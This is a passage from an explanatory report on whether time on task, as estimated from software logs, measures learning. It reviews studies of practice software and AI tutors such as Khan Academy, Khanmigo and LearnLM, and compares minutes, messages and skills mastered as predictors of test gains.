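The same evening can therefore count as 62 minutes or 24. The last logged event is at 20:02, so all three totals leave out any time the student spent working after it. Some analysts estimate that missing time from the student's average for the same kind of action, and some replace suspiciously long gaps in the same way.

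Kovanović, Gašević and colleagues (2015), in *Does Time-on-task Estimation Matter?*, tested how much such choices affect research results. They applied 15 rules for estimating time on task to logs from Moodle, a system that universities use to run courses online, and used the minutes from each rule to predict students' grades. One dataset covered 81 students in a fully online master's course in software engineering. The other covered about 4,000 students in nine first-year courses that combined online work with in-person teaching.

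In the online course, minutes accounted for 6% to 28% of the variation in final grades (R² of 0.06 to 0.28), depending only on the rule for estimating time from clicks. Across five measures of performance, R² differed by an average of 0.15 between the best and worst rules. The rule could also change the direction of a result. With long gaps capped in one way, time spent viewing course resources had a small, non-significant positive association with the final grade. When the analysts instead replaced every gap over ten minutes with the student's own average, the association became clearly negative, so a researcher could have used the same clicks to advise students to read more or to read less.

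The rule mattered less in the nine mixed courses, where R² varied by 0.05 on average and hardly at all in three of them. These models also included simple counts, such as the number of assignments submitted, which provided most of the predictive power and left less for time to explain. No rule was consistently best. Kovanović and colleagues could not tell which rule measured time most accurately, because they had no observations of what students did during the gaps. A rule that yields a higher R² may just fit the quirks of 81 people, so anyone who tries several rules and reports the best will tend to overstate how well time predicts learning.

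In a 2007 study of tutoring software, Ryan Baker compared logs with classroom observers' records and found that 80 seconds without an action was the best single cut-off for identifying off-task behaviour. By that standard, all three gaps in the example would count as off task, including the four-minute one. But a threshold has to suit the activity. Eighty seconds makes sense for software in which pupils enter a step of a maths problem every few seconds, but it is far too short for a student reading a long article.

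No threshold can show what a student does between two clicks that are close together. Judd traced computer use by 1,249 people and found some multitasking in 99% of study sessions. The Facebook users among them spent almost 10% of their study time on Facebook. In a laboratory study by Calderwood and colleagues, 58 students averaged 35 distractions in three hours, totaling 25 minutes, even though they knew they were in an experiment. Kovanović and colleagues point out that time away from the software can also be productive, since a student may be reading a printed text or meeting a study group. Log-based minutes can therefore be too high or too low, and the error will differ from student to student.

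### Better uses of the same logs

In a recent study, Gurung and colleagues used logs to measure how long pupils took to start working. They had a year of data from Cognitive Tutor, a maths program, for 222 pupils in grades 8 to 12. They used bursts of activity by at least five pupils to infer when each class was working. The average delay was almost eight minutes in a session of about 45 minutes.

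Pupils who started later than their classmates did worse. A delay 1 SD longer was associated with a year-end maths score 0.25 SD lower, even after adjusting for the previous year's score. Total time on task added almost nothing to the prediction (0.02 SD), even though it was the more reliable measure. It ranked pupils more consistently from month to month, with a reliability coefficient of 0.94 out of 1, compared with 0.82 for relative delay.

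Total time probably failed as a predictor because it largely measured how many sessions a pupil had attended. It had a correlation of 0.96 with attendance, and classes used the software at different frequencies. Time became a good predictor (0.22 SD) when Gurung and colleagues measured the share of class sessions that a pupil spent working, relative to classmates. This fits Carroll's distinction between opportunity and perseverance, because minutes are more informative when the pupils being compared had the same opportunity to accumulate them.

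Starting late also predicted lower scores in i-Ready, another maths tutor. Seventh-graders who started 1 SD later scored 0.13 SD lower on the state test, after adjustment for the previous year's result. Stopping early and sitting idle had helped to predict scores in Cognitive Tutor but did not in i-Ready. Gurung and colleagues had data on 818 pupils, of whom 717 took the test.

The few minutes of practice lost to a late start are unlikely to lower a pupil's maths score for the year. Gurung and colleagues note that pupils had enough time left to make up for the delay, and they interpret promptness as a sign of motivation and self-management. Promptness can therefore help a teacher identify pupils who may need help. It would be less useful as a target, because forcing every pupil to start on time would remove the delay without making anyone more motivated.

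Averages can also hide when the work happens. Sargent, Hilliger and Baier (2026), in *Beyond Time on Task*, studied 14 engineering courses at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile using logs and a weekly survey of hours worked. The logs and survey agreed closely. Peaks in workload correlated strongly with how difficult students found a course and how much they thought they had learned, and the researchers recommend measures of these peaks over average hours. They did not test what students had learned, so their results support using logs to measure time but do not show whether that time led to learning.

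### Minutes in a chat window

Logs of conversations with an AI tutor contain new kinds of gaps. The software takes time to reply to each message, so a faster model can shorten a session even if the student does the same work. Once the reply appears, a simple message log records nothing until the student sends another message. Kovanović and colleagues faced the same difficulty with forum posts, because Moodle records a post only when the student submits it, so analysts cannot separate reading time from writing time.

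Analysts can at least check whether a student had time to read the reply. Some researchers have estimated the reading of online discussions at 180 words a minute, and others treat anything above 6.5 words a second as skimming. At 180 words a minute, a 360-word explanation takes two minutes to read, and a student who answers it in less than 55 seconds has at best skimmed it. A student who answers after nine minutes may have worked through the problem on paper or watched a video, and the log wouldn't show which. Longer replies also take more time to read, so a wordy tutor can appear more engaging than a concise one.

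Much of the work that a chat supports takes place in other windows. A student may paste in a question, copy the reply into an essay and spend the next hour rewriting it, while the tutor's log shows one minute of use. The log could look the same for a student who hands in the essay without rewriting the reply, so a teacher could not use it to tell which student spent more time on task.

With an AI companion, even the task is unclear. Someone might send a message every ten minutes from 19:00 to 22:00 while cooking and watching television. Counted in full, the 18 gaps between messages add up to three hours. Capping each gap at five minutes gives 90 minutes, and capping it at one minute gives 18. If people message companions intermittently like this but use ChatGPT in short bursts, the finding that they spend nearly four times as long with companions could depend heavily on how the analysts treated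 the gaps.

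## Do more minutes on practice software raise test scores?

The strongest evidence that time on a program leads to learning comes from practice software, which sets exercises, marks the answers and offers hints or videos but doesn't hold a conversation. The classroom studies mostly compared pupils with one another, so differences in ability and in the time each pupil needs also affected the results. With several years of logs from many schools, researchers can instead compare the same pupils and teachers between years of heavier and lighter use.

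*Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (Eames et al., 2026) estimates how practice affected the test scores of over 200,000 pupils in American school districts that had licensed MAP Accelerator. This version of Khan Academy, a non-profit's free maths platform, sets exercises according to a pupil's results on a standardised test called MAP Growth. Pupils in a class that averaged 6.6 hours of practice a year, or about 11 minutes a week, scored 0.031 SD higher than they would have with no practice. Gains rose roughly in proportion to use, and the projected gain at the recommended 30 minutes a week is 0.085 SD.

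In *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms*, Bogdan Yamkovenko of Khan Academy, one of the researchers, explains how they dealt with selection. They used the average minutes of each pupil's classmates instead of the pupil's own, so that a keen child who practises at home doesn't count as a heavy user. They also compared pupils and teachers with themselves in other years, which removes the influence of anything stable, such as a pupil's motivation or a teacher's style.

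Other changes in the same year could still explain the link between software use and scores. The team found that changes in maths practice had no relationship with reading scores, that teachers in the same school tended to change their use together, and that school averages gave essentially the same result as class averages. These checks make it unlikely that teachers were simply getting better at everything. But none of them would detect the effect of a better maths textbook introduced along with the software. Emma Brunskill, a co-author who sits on Khan Academy's research advisory board, acknowledges in Stanford University's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills* that this was not a randomised trial and that other factors could still play a part.

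### The same platform in Uttar Pradesh

*How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) reports a randomised trial in 83 government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh, India. The schools already had access to Khan Academy but hardly used it. In the year before the trial, only 44% of registered pupils in the wider programme opened it at all. The researchers randomly chose 28 schools and gave each a part-time "lab-in-charge" whose only job was to make sure pupils practised. Over 31 weeks, pupils in these schools averaged 47.4 minutes a week on the platform, compared with 7.2 in the control schools, and scored 0.44 SD higher in maths.

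The 0.44 SD figure comes from 74 of the schools. Three control schools could not hold the final test, and the researchers left out six more because they suspected cheating on the first test. In four of those six, the programme had also broken down, for reasons such as a lack of devices or internet access. With the six schools included, the assignment effect is 0.326 SD, which is probably a better guide to what a state could expect from hiring such staff. Even in this larger sample, over 40% of registered pupils did not take the final test, though the share was similar in both groups.

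### The return per hour

Dividing each gain by the extra hours of practice gives a rough return per hour.

| Comparison | Extra practice | Gain in maths | Gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| American districts | 6.6 hours | 0.031 SD | 0.005 SD |
| Uttar Pradesh, 74 schools | 20.8 hours | 0.44 SD | 0.021 SD |
| Uttar Pradesh, 80 schools | 16.8 hours | 0.326 SD | 0.019 SD |

The gain per hour in India is about four times the American one. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the 74 schools is about 0.012 SD per hour.

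One reason is that the Indian programme changed much more than the minutes pupils spent practising. The lab-in-charges taught pupils to use the tablets, kept them off games and chose exercises to match what teachers had covered. They also ran about six weeks of bridge courses to fill gaps from earlier grades, and a campaign rewarded regular practice with certificates, medals and earphones. Any of this could raise scores without adding practice time, so Prentice's criterion probably fails here. Dividing the whole effect by the hours of practice would then credit practice time with gains that came from the staff's work.

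Pupils with a lab-in-charge also learned more per hour of practice. They mastered almost one more skill per hour than control pupils, who mastered about two, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening Implementation of Computer-assisted Learning (CAL) to Improve Student Math Outcomes*, a summary from the research centre that helped to fund the trial. Skills mastered may be a better measure than time in the American data too. Higher-achieving pupils gained most there, partly because they practised more and got through more skills. When the researchers measured use by skills mastered instead of time, stronger and weaker pupils benefited more equally. Brunskill advises teachers to focus on progress through the program, not on time.

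The pupils also differed. Diagnostic tests suggest that eighth-graders in Uttar Pradesh perform four grades below their level on average, so ordinary lessons may teach many of them very little. Exercises at the right level could therefore help them far more than they would help an American pupil who can follow the lesson.

The measured benefit also depends on what the control group did with the time. Treatment and control schools had identical timetables, so Khan Academy sessions in school hours displaced other work. But of the 37 extra minutes of maths practice a week, 15 fell outside school hours, including in the holidays, when control pupils may have been doing no maths. In the American districts, an hour on Khan Academy may have replaced an hour on worksheets or a rival program, which would make the net benefit smaller.

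The last difference is that an independent agency wrote the Indian tests to match the national and state curricula, while MAP Growth adapts its questions to each pupil and spans many grades. Pupils usually improve most on tests close to what they have just practised. *Teaching Teachers to Use Computer Assisted Learning Effectively* (Oreopoulos, Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) reports a large gain of this kind from a small trial in Nashville. Pupils practised one of two topics on Khan Academy, chosen at random, and took a quiz seven days later. In classes that averaged more than 50 minutes of practice, scores were 0.27 SD higher. That is up to about 0.3 SD per hour, some sixty times the American figure in the table, but schools should not expect gains to continue at that rate over a year.

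### The 5 percent problem

Makers of practice software often report results only for pupils who "used it as recommended". Laurence Holt's *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024) collects several of these claims and reports gains of 0.26 SD for Khan Academy, 0.22 SD for i-Ready, 0.20 SD for DreamBox and 0.14 SD for IXL. In the Khan Academy study, 4.7% of pupils had met the recommended 30 minutes a week. *The solution for the 'other 95 percent' to learn math* (Horn, 2024) puts the share at roughly 5% in all four studies. Holt compares this to a doctor who prescribes a drug to 100 patients and finds that 95 did not take it as directed.

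The Khan Academy figure comes from *Estimating the causal effects of Khan Academy MAP Accelerator across demographic subgroups* (2022), by Grimaldi, Weatherholtz and Millwood Hill, who work for the organisation. The paper uses data on 181,000 pupils from the 2020–21 school year. The 0.26 SD is the difference between pupils who averaged at least 30 minutes a week on the software and those who used it for less than 15. The comparison leaves out pupils who never used it because they differed too much from the others before the year began.

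The study's reading scores also provide a good test for selection, because the maths software doesn't teach reading. Pupils who spent more time on it still improved more in reading. To correct for this, Grimaldi and colleagues subtracted the reading difference from the maths difference, which gave their 0.26 SD. The subtraction removes influences that help both subjects equally, such as parents who supervise homework, but not the effect of liking maths or having a good maths teacher. Teacher, school and district together accounted for 57% of the variation in use, so keeping only the heavy users selects classrooms as well as children.

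Grimaldi and colleagues also used units that make the result look larger. They measured growth over the year relative to pupils with the same starting score. Growth varies less between pupils than test scores do, so the same improvement equals more standard deviations of growth than of test scores.

Even if the software caused the whole difference, a district that buys it for everyone should expect an average gain of about 0.03 SD across all pupils. About 5% of pupils gained 0.26 SD, another 9% (those with 15 to 29 minutes a week) gained 0.15 SD, and the remaining 86% gained little or nothing.

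Khan Academy's follow-up for 2021–22, *Elevating Math Scores* (2023), also found few heavy users. Of 329,957 pupils, 18,009 (5.5%) met the recommendation and 41% did not use the software at all. A second analysis compared pupils with themselves a year earlier and found that each additional hour was associated with 0.018 SD more growth. This comparison removes the effect of stable motivation, but a pupil who becomes keener on maths in the second year will probably both practise more and learn more. Eames and colleagues avoided that problem by using classmates' minutes. Their estimate per hour is much smaller, though part of the gap is due to the units.

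### Does a dose have to be taken to work?

Vendors can argue that software, like a drug, should be judged by its effect on the people who use it. Holt partly agrees and doubts that vendors are to blame for low use. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, reasons similarly about a trial of its AI tutor, Khanmigo. He prefers the 0.14 SD gain among pupils who stayed in the programme to the effect of being assigned to it, which was about 0.06 SD (Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*).

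The reply is partly right, since the assignment effect understates what a tool does for people who use it. Researchers can correct for this without comparing keen users with everyone else, by dividing the assignment effect by the difference in take-up between the treatment and control groups. In Uttar Pradesh, 23 of the 28 treatment schools (82%) kept the programme going. Dividing the assignment effect of 0.326 SD by 0.82 gives about 0.40 SD, which matches the researchers' estimate for schools that took part. The calculation assumes that the offer had no effect on the schools that dropped out. The resulting estimate applies to schools that will run the programme when someone helps them, a much broader group than the 5% of pupils who reach the recommended dose unprompted.

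Randomised trials of efforts to increase use give mixed support to the idea that more practice raises test scores. Besides the Nashville trial, Oreopoulos, Gibbs and colleagues randomly assigned some of 216 teachers in Arlington, Texas, a weekly coach to help them use Khan Academy. In grades 3 to 6, where pupils practised for more than 25 minutes a week on average, assigning teachers a coach raised scores by 0.17 standard deviations. In grades 7 and 8, where pupils averaged only 4 minutes a week, it had no significant effect.

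The reported gains were concentrated in classes that averaged at least 35 minutes. That finding is harder to interpret because nobody assigned classes to 35 minutes. The teachers whose classes reached that average believed in the programme from the start, had a clear plan for when pupils would practise and followed up with those who fell behind. Such teachers might get better results with any material.

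In the American data, gains rose roughly in proportion to practice time, up to about 30 hours a year. Brunskill had expected a threshold below which practice would do nothing, but the data don't suggest one. If that is right, the recommended 30 minutes is just a convenient target, and a pupil who does ten minutes gets about a third of the benefit.

Only one of these trials, *Diminishing Marginal Returns to Computer-Assisted Learning* (Bettinger, Fairlie and colleagues, 2022), randomly assigned how much time pupils would spend on the software. It included about 6,000 third-graders in 343 Russian schools. One group did ordinary homework. A second used practice software for 20 to 25 minutes of their weekly homework in each of maths and Russian, and a third used it for twice as long. The software replaced paper exercises, so total homework time stayed about the same, at roughly 43 minutes a week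 in maths.

Maths scores rose by about 0.10 SD with the single dose and 0.09 SD with the double dose. In Russian, the single dose may have raised scores by 0.05 SD, but the double dose did not raise them. All three groups spent about the same time on homework, so time on task can't explain why the software groups did better in maths. More minutes on the software did not raise scores further, but the company could not supply complete usage data, and some double-dose classes may have done less than their teachers assigned.

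De Barros, Ganimian and Venkatachalam (2021) tested compulsory extra practice in a randomised trial of 4,461 pupils in Indian private schools who were already using maths software. Control pupils moved to the next unit as soon as they finished one, while the others had to complete practice exercises first. After six months, the average effect of the extra practice was close to zero, although pupils who had started with low scores did 0.14 SD better than similar pupils in the control group. In Brazil, Ferman, Finamor and Lima (2019) studied schools that replaced one ordinary maths lesson a week with a Khan Academy session. Pupils' attitudes to maths improved, but their maths scores did not rise on average.

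The same program can raise test scores in one place and lower them in another. Among the year-long trials that Oreopoulos, Gibbs and colleagues review, Cognitive Tutor had both the best and worst results. Ninth-graders who used it for algebra scored 0.29 SD higher than those in ordinary classes, but pupils who used it for geometry in Baltimore scored 0.19 SD lower. The Baltimore researchers reported that pupils had moved through the material too slowly to cover what was on the test.

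### Patterns of use that predict more use

Besides counting minutes, developers and researchers sometimes sort users into types, such as pupils who watch the videos first or pupils who keep revising their answers. *Study-Strategy Clusters from EdNet Logs Track Engagement, Not Mastery* (Lyu, Li and Yang, 2026) tested whether such types predict learning. The researchers took 5,000 active users of a platform for practising the TOEIC, an English test, and split each user's history in half by the number of questions answered. An algorithm grouped the users into five clusters by how they studied in the first half, and the researchers then looked at what the same users did in the second half.

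The clusters explained 10.6% of the variation in whether people stayed active across later sessions and 2.1% of the variation in whether they completed items. They explained 0.3% of the variation in accuracy on the last 20 questions that users answered at the first attempt and without help, which was not statistically significant. Grouping people only by how much they practised explained 0.1% of the variation in accuracy. A company could therefore use early behaviour to predict which customers will stay, much as Meta did with its chatbot, but learn almost nothing from it about which of them will answer correctly.

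A score on 20 questions is noisy, and only about 2,900 of the users had enough unaided answers to get one. The study also compares different people, who need different amounts of practice, so it doesn't contradict the finding that American pupils scored higher in years when their classes practised more. Lyu and colleagues measured how accurate people were at the end, not how much they had improved, so a cluster of weak starters who had learned a great deal could finish with the same accuracy as a cluster of average starters who had learned nothing.

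## In trials of AI tutors, do time and learning move together?

With practice software such as Khan Academy, students solve the exercises themselves. An AI tutor can solve exercises or write essays for them, so an hour with a tutor may include much less of the student's own work. But a good explanation can also reduce the time a student needs to learn, which is the denominator in Carroll's model. Fewer minutes could therefore mean that the tutor teaches efficiently or that it does the student's work, and trials suggest that either can happen.

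### Finishing sooner

*AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI tutor built for a Harvard physics course. Each student took two lessons in random order, one with the tutor and one in an active-learning class, where students work on problems instead of listening to a lecture. According to *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), students gained roughly twice as much from the tutor lesson, on a test taken straight afterwards. They also spent less time on it, so judging the lessons by time spent would have favored the one with smaller gains. The test didn't measure how much they remembered later.

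*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports that Strömberg and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern among secondary students in China. AI lowered exam scores, and the loss was concentrated among the students who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but spent as long on homework as those without it scored the same on the exam. The fast finishers had probably let the AI do their homework, but they may also have cared less about the exam, since the study didn't assign how fast students worked.

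### More problems solved, lower exam scores

Practice scores can be even more misleading than time on task, because they look like learning. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned high-school students in Turkey to practise maths with no AI, with an ordinary GPT-4 chat, or with a guarded tutor that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*. Both forms of AI improved performance during practice, and the guarded tutor did so more. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chat did worse than those who had practised without AI. The guarded tutor largely avoided this harm but produced no clear gain.

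Ranked by practice scores, the guarded tutor came first, the ordinary chat second and practice without AI last. On the exam, which students took without AI, those who had used the guarded tutor scored about the same as those who had practiced without AI, and those who had used the ordinary chat scored lower than both. Contractor and Reyes put the difference between the two AI versions at 0.18 SD. A practice score obtained with AI measures the tool's contribution as well as the student's.

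### The same minutes, with and without AI

To find out whether AI changes how much students learn in a given time, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which students could use ChatGPT or other AI tools. Students could stop early, but most used all the time. Those without AI averaged 32.6 minutes, and access to AI changed the average by only 0.2 minutes.

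Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 SD) on a short test taken without it immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 SD), although chance could more easily explain that difference (p = 0.068; the usual threshold is 0.05). The first result overstates the gain, because students with AI access were more likely to break the rules during the test. Excluding those who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session a week later.

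Total time was the same in both groups, so it can't explain the gain. Students with AI reported spending about 5 percentage points less of their time on writing and about 4 points more on reading and searching for information.

AI users also differed widely in how they used ChatGPT. From the logs, Contractor and Reyes classified 61% of them as working with the AI, mostly by asking it to explain things, and 9% as having it do the work. The rest mostly did both. Graders rated the essays of students who had the AI do the work 1.5 SD above those of the group without AI. When these students wrote another essay without AI a week later, graders rated it 0.14 SD below that group's. Students who had asked for explanations were still 0.24 SD ahead on the test a week later (p = 0.095). The comparison is only suggestive, because students chose how to use the AI and the 9% who had it do the work were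 only six or seven people.

### One hour for everyone

In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) fixed the time at one hour. They recruited 2,383 adults, most of them aged 18 to 24, to prepare for the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. Participants took a 27-question test in either quantitative or verbal reasoning. They then spent the hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with an expert human tutor on a video call, or watching educational videos unrelated to the exam. Afterward, they took a second test without help.

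Scores rose by 6.15 percentage points more with AI tutoring than with the unrelated videos (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 8.21), or between one and two more correct answers. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. The AI groups' average gain was 0.58 points lower, and the 90% confidence interval (−2.18 to 1.03) was well within the 4.09-point limit that Northcutt and colleagues had set for equivalence. The evidence that AI tutoring matches human tutoring is weaker than the evidence that it beats no tutoring, because it depends on 140 sessions with human tutors and equivalence did not hold for the verbal test alone.

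Session length could not predict who learned more, because everyone's session lasted an hour. Northcutt and colleagues looked instead at what happened during the hour. In the quantitative sessions, they found a chain of associations:

- When the AI took ten seconds longer to reply, students sent about five fewer messages.
- Students who sent ten more messages got about half a practice problem more right at the first attempt.
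- Students who got ten more practice problems right gained 5.6 points more on the test.

If more messages caused more correct practice, and more correct practice caused higher test scores, ten extra messages would add half a correct practice problem and about 0.3 points on the test, which is less than a tenth of a question. A company that doubled the number of messages per session could report much higher engagement, but its students would learn almost nothing extra.

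The links may instead reflect selection, since nobody assigned students to send more messages or solve more problems. The link between reply time and messages is partly mechanical, because an hour has room for more exchanges when each takes less time. Northcutt and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They ran 276 tests across several definitions of engagement and practice, and chose which definition to display after seeing the results. The three quantitative links were still statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. But the link between messages in the first half-hour and correct practice in the second was not statistically significant (p = 0.091).

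None of the links was significant in the verbal sessions, although all pointed in the same direction. Students there wrote fewer but longer messages, so message counts may mean something different. Across the 12 AI tutors used for both tests, average messages and average gain were only weakly related (rank correlation 0.20). Students sent GPT-5.5 Pro the fewest messages, but it had the second-highest average gain. However, gains did not differ detectably between the tutors, so there was little variation for message counts to explain.

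The trial had no group that spent the hour on GRE practice problems alone. Students with an AI tutor answered roughly 20 practice problems each, while those watching videos did no GRE work, so the 6.15 points combine the effects of practice and the tutor's teaching. If a practice-alone group had gained 5 points more than the video group, the tutor's explanations would account for about one point, and students could get most of the benefit from a book of problems with an answer key. If practice alone had added only one point, the explanations would account for most of the 6.15 points.

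### Adding a tutor to the same software

In the NUMI trial in March 2026, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Hamilton County, Tennessee, to practise maths with or without an AI tutor for one class period. Both groups used NUMI, a platform the researchers built for the experiment, with short videos, exercises and worked solutions. The tutor gave a first hint on request and, after a mistake, guided the pupil through the solution step by step. Pupils without the tutor saw the worked solution. About a week later, everyone took a test with two questions on the topic they had practised and two on a topic they had not.

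The researchers also randomly assigned half the pupils to a mastery rule, which required three correct answers in a row before a pupil could move on. This comes close to testing whether more time helps. Among pupils without the AI tutor, the rule added 6.7 minutes and 4.6 questions to the first exercise and raised the share who got three in a row by 28.7 percentage points. A week later, pupils who had practised under the rule did no better on the test.

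Most of the extra practice seems to have been unproductive. The 4.6 extra questions produced only 1.2 more correct answers, so some pupils may have been stuck, or guessing until they got a streak. The rule also left less class time for the second exercise. A small benefit could also have gone undetected, because the whole practice session raised the chance of answering a question correctly on the first exercise by only about 4 percentage points.

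The AI tutor slowed pupils down. Without the mastery rule, pupils with the tutor spent 1.6 minutes longer on the first exercise and completed one question fewer. Under the rule, they completed about three fewer than pupils without the tutor, but they recovered better from mistakes. Their next answer was 8.5 percentage points more likely to be right, and they needed about one attempt fewer to reach a correct answer, though reaching it took 2.9 minutes longer. The tutor would therefore look like a failure on a dashboard of questions completed but engaging on one of time per question.

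On the delayed test, 40.2% of pupils who had both the tutor and the mastery rule answered the question on the first exercise correctly, compared with 37.0% of those who had only the rule. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.065). The two groups did almost equally well on the matching question from the topic they had not practised, as one would expect if the tutor had taught them something. The gain is small, but so was the amount of tutoring, and it is similar in size to the effect of the practice itself. Without the mastery rule, the AI tutor made almost no difference to delayed scores. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that pupils have more reason to use help when they can't skip past a mistake.

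Tutoring can also take longer than it should. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a seven-week trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. Their classes used Eedi, a maths platform, for an hour a week. After a wrong answer, 91 pupils received written hints and 74 received tutoring by chat. The trial randomly assigned each chat either to a human tutor or to LearnLM, a Google model whose draft messages a human tutor could approve, edit or replace.

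Pupils with LearnLM corrected their mistake on the next attempt 93% of the time, compared with 91% for human tutoring and 65% for hints. That attempt was at the same question they had just been helped with, so the first question of the next unit is a better test of learning. Pupils answered it correctly after 66.2% of LearnLM chats, 60.7% of chats with a human tutor alone and 56.2% of hints. LearnLM's lead over human tutors is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4 points. Its lead over hints is much clearer, but a chat takes longer than reading a hint, so part of the benefit may come from the extra time.

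The human tutors sent about three-quarters of LearnLM's drafts with no changes or only tiny ones. Their most common reason for editing, behind 44% of the edits, was to adjust the pace so that pupils did not get exasperated. One tutor described the model asking a pupil to explain an answer further when the pupil had understood it and wanted to move on. Without the tutors, such conversations would have had more minutes and messages, and pupils would have spent some of that extra time frustrated. The results therefore apply to LearnLM with a human editor, whose changes may have removed some of the least useful time.

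### A large percentage of very little

An intervention can raise use sharply and still leave it too low to affect learning. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials of an AI reading platform with primary-school pupils, one with 174 pupils in after-school programmes and one with 181 in school. The researchers randomly assigned some pupils to work in small groups with a human helper, who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but did not teach reading. The helpers were programme staff in the after-school trial and older pupils in the in-school trial. The remaining pupils were supposed to use the platform alone.

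Every pupil was meant to have at least two 30-minute sessions a week. Pupils without a helper averaged 2.2 minutes a week after school and 5.2 minutes in school, and nearly half never used the platform. Helpers raised the number of stories pupils read by 80% in school and by 71% after school. The after-school increase was from 0.28 to 0.48 stories a week, or about four extra stories over the whole trial. Weekly use rose by 4.4 minutes in school and 1.0 minute after school, though the after-school increase was not statistically significant at the usual level. Use and stories read rose even though helpers spent part of each session on conversation instead of reading.

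Reading scores did not improve in either trial. The estimated effects were slightly negative (−0.05 and −0.13 SD), with wide margins of error. Use and learning did not move together, but the trials were unlikely to detect a link even if there was one. Even in school, helpers added only about 98 minutes of use over the whole trial. Eames and colleagues estimated how much time on Khan Academy raises scores in maths, and at that rate the extra minutes would raise reading scores by less than 0.01 SD. Carly Robinson, who led the research, told Chalkbeat in *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* that pupils never came close to using the tutor enough to show whether it works.

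### Thirty minutes a week around a tutor

Pupils can spend a long time on Khan Academy without talking to its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which asks guiding questions and doesn't give answers. In a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose one or two grades per school to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their daily remedial maths sessions. The other grades carried on with small-group teaching, worksheets and, in most schools, other practice software.

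Pupils in the grades assigned to the programme averaged 30 minutes a week on the platform, while the others spent almost none. Assignment raised maths scores by about 0.06 SD per school year, and by about 0.08 SD in the second year, so platform time and scores rose together. Attendance at remedial maths sessions was 94% in both groups, so total time in remedial maths did not rise, and the programme must have worked by improving what pupils did in those sessions.

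Pupils made little use of the tutor itself. Although 96% tried Khanmigo, message logs from the second year show that the median pupil used it on only a third of the days they practised. The median pupil messaged it in 17% of exercise sessions when they made a mistake, which is when a tutor should be most useful. Most messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions (39%) or clicks on suggested prompts (24%). Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Bare answers are to be expected when a tutor keeps asking questions, so they don't prove that pupils weren't thinking.

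The gains are close to what practice alone would produce. Pupils in the programme practised for an average of 5.7 hours in the first year and 10.8 in the second. Eames and colleagues found a return of 0.0047 SD per hour for Khan Academy without AI, which would mean gains of about 0.03 and 0.05 SD for those hours. The trial's estimates were 0.02 and 0.08 SD. The second-year estimate has a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.16 SD, so the tutor may have added nothing, but the data are also consistent with a contribution of about 0.1 SD.

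The trial can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of the tutor, because the same random assignment gave pupils both. Dividing the combined effect by hours of practice gives about 0.007 SD per hour. Dividing it by conversations gives 0.040 SD for each weekly chat with Khanmigo, which a maker could present as proof that the tutor works. Oreopoulos and Low think this second figure is more likely the effect of practice divided by a small number of chats.

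Comparisons among the pupils who had Khanmigo also favour practice. Each additional skill that a pupil mastered per week was associated with scores 0.015 SD higher. Neither chats nor minutes improved the prediction once the analysis included skills. Minutes still matter because pupils need time to master skills, but the result supports Brunskill's advice to look at progress rather than minutes. Pupils chose how much to chat, so the comparison can't rule out a benefit from chatting.

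Platform minutes were a poor guide even to how much pupils used the tutor. Over the second year, practice among pupils still in the remedial programme rose from 42 to 48 minutes a week, while chats stayed at about 2.6 a week. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically on the exercise page, but the share of exercise sessions in which pupils sent a message did not detectably change. To test the tutor, researchers would have to switch it on for some pupils and off for others on the same platform, as the NUMI trial did.

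The results may also somewhat overstate the programme's effect, because MAP Growth was used both to guide the choice of exercises and to measure the outcome. Oreopoulos and Low also registered the Tennessee state test as a main outcome, but those results are not yet available.

### Whose work the minutes contain

In these trials, extra or saved minutes mean different things depending on whether the student or the AI does the thinking. Skipping an unneeded explanation can save a student as much time as pasting the question into the AI, but only pasting in the question takes away practice. In research by Liu and colleagues that Contractor and Reyes cite, people who asked an AI for hints later scored 0.29 SD higher on unaided problems than people who asked it for answers. Selection could also explain some of that difference, since the two groups may have differed before they used the AI.

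Experiments that steer people towards one kind of use avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes found six that randomly assigned learners to different ways of using the same AI tool, such as a prompt that withholds answers or a requirement to take notes. Encouraging learners to do more of the thinking raised later test scores in four of them, including the trial by Bastani and colleagues. In the fifth, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the tool but did not raise their exam scores. The sixth found no clear difference in learning between students who used a step-by-step tutor and those who used ordinary ChatGPT.

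Withholding answers therefore seems to prevent some harm, but it doesn't guarantee learning. Khanmigo withheld answers, and most pupils rarely asked it anything. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues suggest that pupils in the Turkish trial may have lost interest in the guarded tutor once they realised it would not solve the problems for them.

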